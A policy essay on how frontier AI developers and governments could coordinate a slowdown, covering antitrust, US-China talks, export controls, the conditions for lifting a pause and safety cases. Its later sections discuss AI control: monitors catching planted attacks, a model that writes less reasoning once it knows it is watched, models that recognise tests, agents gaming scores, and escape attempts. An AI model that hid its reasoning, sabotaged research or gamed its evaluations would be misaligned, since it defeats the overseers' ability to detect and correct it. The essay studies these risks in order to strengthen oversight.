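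Each company may slow down on its own, and rivals may jointly ask Congress for a law. The antitrust risk is greatest when rivals agree on when to train a model or how long to wait before using it. Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses, so lawyers may advise against even cooperation that a court would allow. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are allowed.

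Government permission could take several forms:

- The Justice Department can state that it doesn't intend to challenge a proposed agreement. This is fairly simple, but it wouldn't stop customers or competitors from suing.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give participants a defence against competition claims. It used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The president would first have to find a threat to national defence or preparedness.
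- Congress could exempt a particular agreement, such as a common waiting period.
- Congress could order every frontier developer to wait. The companies then wouldn't need an agreement at all.

Amodei prefers a legal requirement. He calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). Since laws take time, he wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime.

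The American Conservative objects that his proposals would create a cartel. Unlike members of an ordinary cartel, companies in a waiting period could still sell their existing models and compete on price. But the wait could protect whoever was ahead when it began. Any antitrust exemption should therefore cover only the wait and the related safety tests, require a government official to attend the companies' meetings, and expire unless Congress renews it.

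### Whether Washington and Beijing want a slowdown

Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends mainly on China. The payoff table assumed that both sides would rather slow down together than race, but neither government has said it would.

In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports that President Trump argues the United States must not lose its lead, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto says Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was joking, but appealing to the prize is a reasonable strategy, since a president who doubts the danger might still want credit for an agreement.

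The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. The Brussels Times argues that China has good reasons to refuse. China appears to be closing the gap in advanced models, and it is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A joint slowdown would keep China in second place just as these advantages began to matter. Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", which gives Beijing little reason to see the offer as neutral. A country that is behind may therefore gain less from a joint slowdown than from racing, and better inspections would not change that.

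During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Xi did not agree to slow down AI development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry also gave November as the date and described the subject as the risks and benefits of AI.

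On 11 November 2026, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had "begun that important work". He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The report doesn't mention a completed November session or any discussion of a slowdown.

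A channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other would need some of the same parts as an agreement to slow AI research, though it would do far less. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. He thinks a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Working out that threshold would give officials some practice for the harder job of agreeing on what should trigger a slowdown in research.

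Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He says the September results may already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations will allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the United States can't count on a joint slowdown soon and will have to decide how much of its lead it is willing to give up to slow down without China.

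### How large the American lead is

Amodei writes, in a passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Estimates of that lead are fairly consistent. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the gap at six to nine months.

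ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US lead over China is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It also argues that Chinese developers depend on the American companies they are chasing, because they train models on those companies' outputs, copy techniques that others have already proved, and buy training data after the price has fallen. The article compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader and loses some of that shelter if the leader slows down.

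The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months shorter, which the institute attributes to distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Delaying releases would use up less, since Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to copy. But a brake would have to combine such delays with a limit on how laboratories use their models internally.

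ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce, and the size of the computing advantage is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one, and Freedom Frequency uses about seven. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. A ninefold advantage would then be worth about ten months and a sevenfold one about nine. America would lose a little over three months by giving up half its computing power, which is longer than the 75-day wait in the illustration.

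Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States could not. If four American companies shared a ninefold advantage in computing power equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. Their lead would then be three or four months, about as much time as the wait would use up. An American slowdown is therefore much safer while China's chips remain divided among competing companies.

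### Export controls as a way to buy time

Amodei wants the United States to widen its lead over China and use part of that lead to slow down. He supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has endorsed three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier models and that American controls already protect a substantial advantage. It estimates that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With a 24-month lead, the United States could delay by four months and still be 20 months ahead.

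The companies have also made distillation harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data distillers can collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The protections mainly hide a model's reasoning. But when a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and can train another model on that record. Distillation may therefore remain easiest in coding, the skill that matters most for AI research.

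Export controls make it safer for America to slow down alone, but stricter controls could also make a joint slowdown less likely, because they may strengthen the belief in Beijing that whoever first builds human-level AI wins everything. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this belief. If both governments hold it, a pact becomes much harder to sustain. In the payoff table, raising the value of racing alone from 4 to 10 means that the average penalty for cheating has to exceed 7 instead of 1.

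Offering access to chips in return for inspections could ease this conflict. The Montreal Protocol did something similar by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. The United States could let a Chinese developer buy a limited number of chips if the developer accepted a waiting period and outside evaluators, and would stop the sales if the developer broke the rules. The United States would give up some of its lead, and chips already delivered would be hard to recover, so the first sales should be small.

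Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is partly psychological because people treat China's ambitions and resources as if they were finished models. Congress could make the question harder to avoid by setting a number in law. For example, it could require a review of the waiting period if the measured US lead fell below four months.

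### Whether a slowdown helps the least careful developer

Favaro and Clark warned in June that the least cautious developers could catch up during a slowdown, and that risk is real. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that whatever is worrying about the best American models will appear in Chinese ones about six months later. Most Chinese developers also let anyone download their best models, so users can remove the safeguards. The article also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that "every month counts" with a lead of only six to nine months.

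Racing ahead doesn't stop the follower from building dangerous models, and may even help it build them sooner, because the follower learns from the leader's work. If the follower depends on the leader as heavily as ChinaTalk believes, a slowdown would delay dangerous models on both sides. The leader can use the delay to repair software that the follower's models might attack, as OpenAI did when it reported the flaw in Brotli.

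The least careful developer could also be American. A voluntary slowdown would reward any domestic company that refused to join, and export controls would not restrain that company. This is the best argument for imposing the wait by law on every frontier developer in the country, even if the companies would prefer voluntary commitments.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. People use that scenario to justify racing, but it is where his question weakens their case most. A country that wins the race with a model it can't control is itself a careless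 developer, so winning has not kept the model out of careless hands.

The objection that waiting lets a less careful developer overtake is strongest when the lead is short and the follower can advance without help. Under those conditions, a 75-day wait would let the follower overtake within a few generations of models. The objection is much weaker against a 14-day wait, or against a longer wait that every American company observes while Chinese developers remain at least six months behind.

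## Deciding when to lift the brake

Each month of a slowdown uses up more of the lead, but lifting the brake too early wastes the months already spent. The parties therefore need to agree on the condition for lifting it before they slow down. That condition can take three forms, which differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof.

| Release condition | Who bears the burden of proof | How it fails |
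|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone who wants the brake to stay on | The date arrives before the safety work is done |
| A list of completed safety work | The developer has to show that it did the work; critics have to show that the work wasn't enough | The developer ticks every box and the danger remains |
| A demonstration that the next step is safe | The developer | Nobody can supply the proof, so the pause never ends |

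### A date, a list or a demonstration

A fixed date is the easiest condition to check, and companies may accept it more readily because they know when they can resume. But the danger may not have passed by then. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI will take four months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would end before the evaluators had finished. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency extend the wait, but the agency would have to justify the extension, mostly with data the company holds. If the data came late, the wait would end by default and the company could resume using the model.

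A list gives staff clear tasks and works well when everyone knows what the problem is. OpenAI resumed training in October after repairing flaws in its own systems, and a red team can check whether a repaired flaw is gone. But a list works badly if a company can complete an item without getting the intended result. For example, it can complete "test the monitors" even if the monitors miss half of the sabotage. "The monitors catch 95 of 100 planted attacks" is a better item, though the company could still meet it by planting easy attacks.

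Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January, and will start then only if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Competition makes that judgement harder to trust. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to decide by January that its progress is good enough.

With a demonstration, the brake stays on until the developer proves that the next step is safe. Rodriguez compares this to a skyscraper whose builders may add floors only once they have shown that the building is safe. She likes that the delay lasts exactly as long as needed, but thinks today's safety tests are too weak to support such a proof. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a condition in November. Developers would agree on capability limits and not cross them until people's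 ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He didn't define the milestone precisely, and if nobody invented such a tool, the limits would never lift.

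When AI speeds up its own development, it is still best to require the developer to show that it is safe to lift the brake, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The adjudicator can reduce the risk of an endless pause by publishing the standard in advance, answering each application by a deadline, and listing the missing evidence whenever it refuses one. A minimum waiting period would give outsiders time to read the application.

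### How a safety case works

Engineers in other industries call such a demonstration a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. A safety case has one main claim, which is broken into smaller claims with evidence attached to each. If a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, the reader can see which claims fail with it. The case covers only the stated use, so a case for letting a model answer customers' questions doesn't show that the same model can safely design its successor.

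After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit safety cases to a regulator. But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Somebody therefore needs to have the job of looking for reasons why a safety case is wrong.

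*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the method to decisions about developing and deploying AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends it to training runs already under way. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI behaves in new and complex ways at each new level of capability.

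*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes the procedure. Once the training team has written its case, another staff member looks for weaknesses in it, writes a dissent and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must reply before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

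That last rule is the best part of the proposal because it requires the developer to keep its evidence valid after the restart. The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow all of them and then use the finished model to build its successor at full speed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring a safety review before staff may use a model for practical work, and another before the public can. But finding that a model is safe to use doesn't show that people can keep up with the research it does.

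In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that even the full set of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that developers would work through a list of risks, which can omit the one that matters. He also wants a company to treat any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if its safeguards prevent it. He is right, because a failed escape attempt is evidence of a problem with the model, even though it also shows that the safeguards worked.

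### A case for resuming AI-led research

Suppose Northfield, the fictional company in the specimen order, wants permission to use its model N-5 to develop N-6. Its main claim would be that N-5 can do a stated amount of capability research without an unacceptable risk that people lose the ability to notice and correct what it does. The first four claims in the table come from Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz lists them. The other three are specific to AI-led research.

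| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage N-5 to subvert its developer | Records of its training tasks and graders | Tasks on which cheating earned a high score |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results from testers who tried hard to provoke it | A successful provocation |
| N-5 has not attempted subversion inside the company | Complete, tamper-proof records of its work | One attempt, even if a safeguard blocked it |
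| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | The share of planted attacks that monitors catch | Reasoning that N-5 doesn't write down |
| People can review N-5's research | The share of planted faults that reviewers find at their normal workload | Reviewers who approve work faster than they can read it |
| Northfield can stop N-5 and undo its changes | Unannounced drills | An agent that keeps running after the stop order |
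| N-6 will not outgrow the safeguards before the next review | A forecast of its abilities and a limit on its training run | Early copies that exceed the forecast |

The more work Northfield wants N-5 to do, the stronger its evidence has to be. If N-5 completes 3,000 realistic test tasks without attempting sabotage, Northfield can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. If N-5 then does 100,000 research tasks, up to 100 of them could still contain sabotage, and monitors that catch 95% of it would miss five. If N-5 did only 2,000 tasks, with the same test results and monitors, the expected number of missed attempts would be at most 0.1. Northfield could therefore make a reasonable case for a small amount of AI-led research long before it could make one for normal use.

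This calculation assumes that N-5 behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Clean results are weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track this ability and set levels of it at which training would be blocked.

Northfield may find the claim about reasoning hardest to support. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote much less in its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, when it learned that somebody was reading it. In its November essay on keeping people in control, OpenAI proposed that the criteria for crossing the first shared capability threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. That is a sensible place to start, because a developer that can't tell what its model is trying to do will struggle to support most of the other claims too.

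### What the time would be used for

A slowdown gives developers time to collect this evidence and fix the problems they find. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that with an extra year or two spent on alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He would also use the time for better engineering, more testing, and studying what happens inside models (interpretability). His estimate is an informed guess, and the evidence that more time helps is much stronger for some of this work than for the rest.

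The case for taking more time is strongest for security. During its 11-day pause, OpenAI found and closed escape routes. Over the summer, it had already put substantial engineering work into meeting its new standards, which delayed frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Outside review also benefits from more time, as METR and Redwood found when they extended their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

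For alignment, the best recent evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks (where users talk a model out of its rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, scored the results on several public safety benchmarks, and tried again. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

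In the deception test, Claude made more than 150 attempts on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the safety gap on average over several runs. Six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules proposed methods that closed 20% on average. Across the ten failures, the agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, whose alignment scores then came close to those of the released version.

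These results apply only to failures that people already know how to measure. Agents can improve a deception score because a benchmark exists, but it is much harder to score whether a model quietly weakens its successor's safeguards. Agents may also learn to raise the score without fixing the model. In Anthropic's earlier project on weak supervisors, the agents found ways to game the scoring, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Also, a model 4.7 times the size of Gemma-2-2B is still tiny compared with frontier models.

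On average, the study's agents overtook the best human ideas after about six hours of trial and error, and starting from human ideas didn't improve their results. If that holds for larger models, a developer could fix a measurable failure in a few days with enough computing power, without a long pause. People would then do better to spend the months of a slowdown working out how to measure the failures that have no good test yet.

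Interpretability could help with that, and the research company Goodfire is due to examine the internals of OpenAI's models during training. But nobody knows how long it will take researchers to learn to read a model's intentions reliably. This uncertainty underlies much of the disagreement about how long a slowdown should last. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which careful work and moderate caution make the risks very small. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems but sees no explanation for why Amodei expects them to keep doing so. If Mowshowitz is right to doubt it, developers could fix the known faults during a slowdown of a few months but would not solve the hardest problem.

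### Whether progress would jump afterwards

Chip factories and researchers keep working during a pause on large training runs. Critics of pauses call the resulting stock of unused chips and ideas an overhang, and warn that developers will use it all at once when the pause ends.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year. The first run after a one-year halt would have nine times the effective computing power (computing power multiplied by efficiency) of the last run before it. A developer that trained a new model every four months would have made the same gain in three steps of about 2.1 times each, and people could have studied the two intermediate models first.

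Even then, the developer would only be back where it would have been without the halt. An overhang doesn't make a pause speed up progress overall, but it removes the gradual improvement that lets people find problems in weaker models first. This is a real loss because, as Amodei argues, alignment researchers need capable models to study.

There is some evidence that ideas accumulate. Rodriguez mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled the best American ones in early 2025 while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A developer held below a cap would have the same reason to become more efficient, and could apply those gains to a much larger run once the cap was lifted. OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to reuse the base model for more reinforcement learning, so most of the work was not wasted.

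Battleships show a similar pattern. The United States commissioned none between 1923 and 1941, mostly because of naval treaties, and the first new one was about a third faster than its predecessor. Engineers had meanwhile improved steam turbines in other ships. The increase in speed was large, but it took 17 years, so the treaties still slowed battleship development.

Other evidence suggests that an AI overhang would be smaller than ninefold. Some ideas, like the transformer, help mainly in large runs, so researchers couldn't confirm them during a halt. Investors might also fund fewer data centres if they expected a long pause. The size of the overhang depends even more on what the brake restricts. A ban on large training runs lets AI agents keep searching for better algorithms, while a limit on AI-led research slows that search. If efficiency then improved at a third of its usual rate, a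 one-year halt to large runs would leave an overhang of about 4.3-fold instead of ninefold.

The size of the overhang also depends heavily on the length of the pause. With the original figures, effective computing power grows by about 9% in 14 days, 29% in six weeks and 57% in 75 days. All of these increases are smaller than the usual 2.1-fold increase from one model to the next. Overhang is therefore a good argument against a long halt that ends all at once, but a poor one against a waiting period.

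### Lifting the brake in steps

After a long halt, the adjudicator could let training runs grow in stages and require tests between them. The limit on training runs has to rise faster than the resources available to developers, or the overhang will never shrink. If those resources grow ninefold a year, letting developers double their effective computing power every four months is too slow, because it raises the limit only eightfold a year. Letting them triple it every four months raises the limit 27-fold a year, which would eliminate a ninefold overhang in two years. A one-year halt could therefore require two more years of controlled release.

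Effective computing power is hard to check because each developer keeps its efficiency secret. Perplexity would be easier to use, although Pachocki admits it is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Comparing successive models from the same developer largely avoids that problem. Perplexity doesn't reflect gains made after pretraining, so the adjudicator would also need to test how well a model does research. An embedded evaluator should run both measurements, since outsiders can't verify scores from a company's internal code.

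The developer also needs steps for what its AI may do. Northfield's release could look like this:

| Step | What N-5 may do | What Northfield must show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and security work only | No sabotage in 3,000 realistic tests; monitors catch 95% of planted attacks |
| 2 | 2,000 capability-research tasks on small models, each with human approval | No attempts at subversion; monitors catch 99.5% of planted attacks |
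| 3 | 20,000 tasks, including work on N-6, with thorough review of a random sample | Reviewers still find planted faults at this pace; N-6 stays within its forecast |
| 4 | Normal research use, with continued monitoring | A new safety case before N-6 may do capability research |

Step 3 has ten times as many tasks as step 2, so to keep the expected number of missed attacks the same, the monitors can miss only 0.5% of attacks instead of 5%. To show with 95% confidence that its monitors are that good, Northfield would have to plant about 600 realistic attacks, and the monitors would have to catch them all. Northfield could prepare many of these attacks while N-5 was still limited to safety work.

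If N-5 attempted subversion at any step, it would go back to step 1, and Northfield would have to make its case again. That would give some staff a reason to explain away an ambiguous attempt, so an outside evaluator should decide what counts as one.
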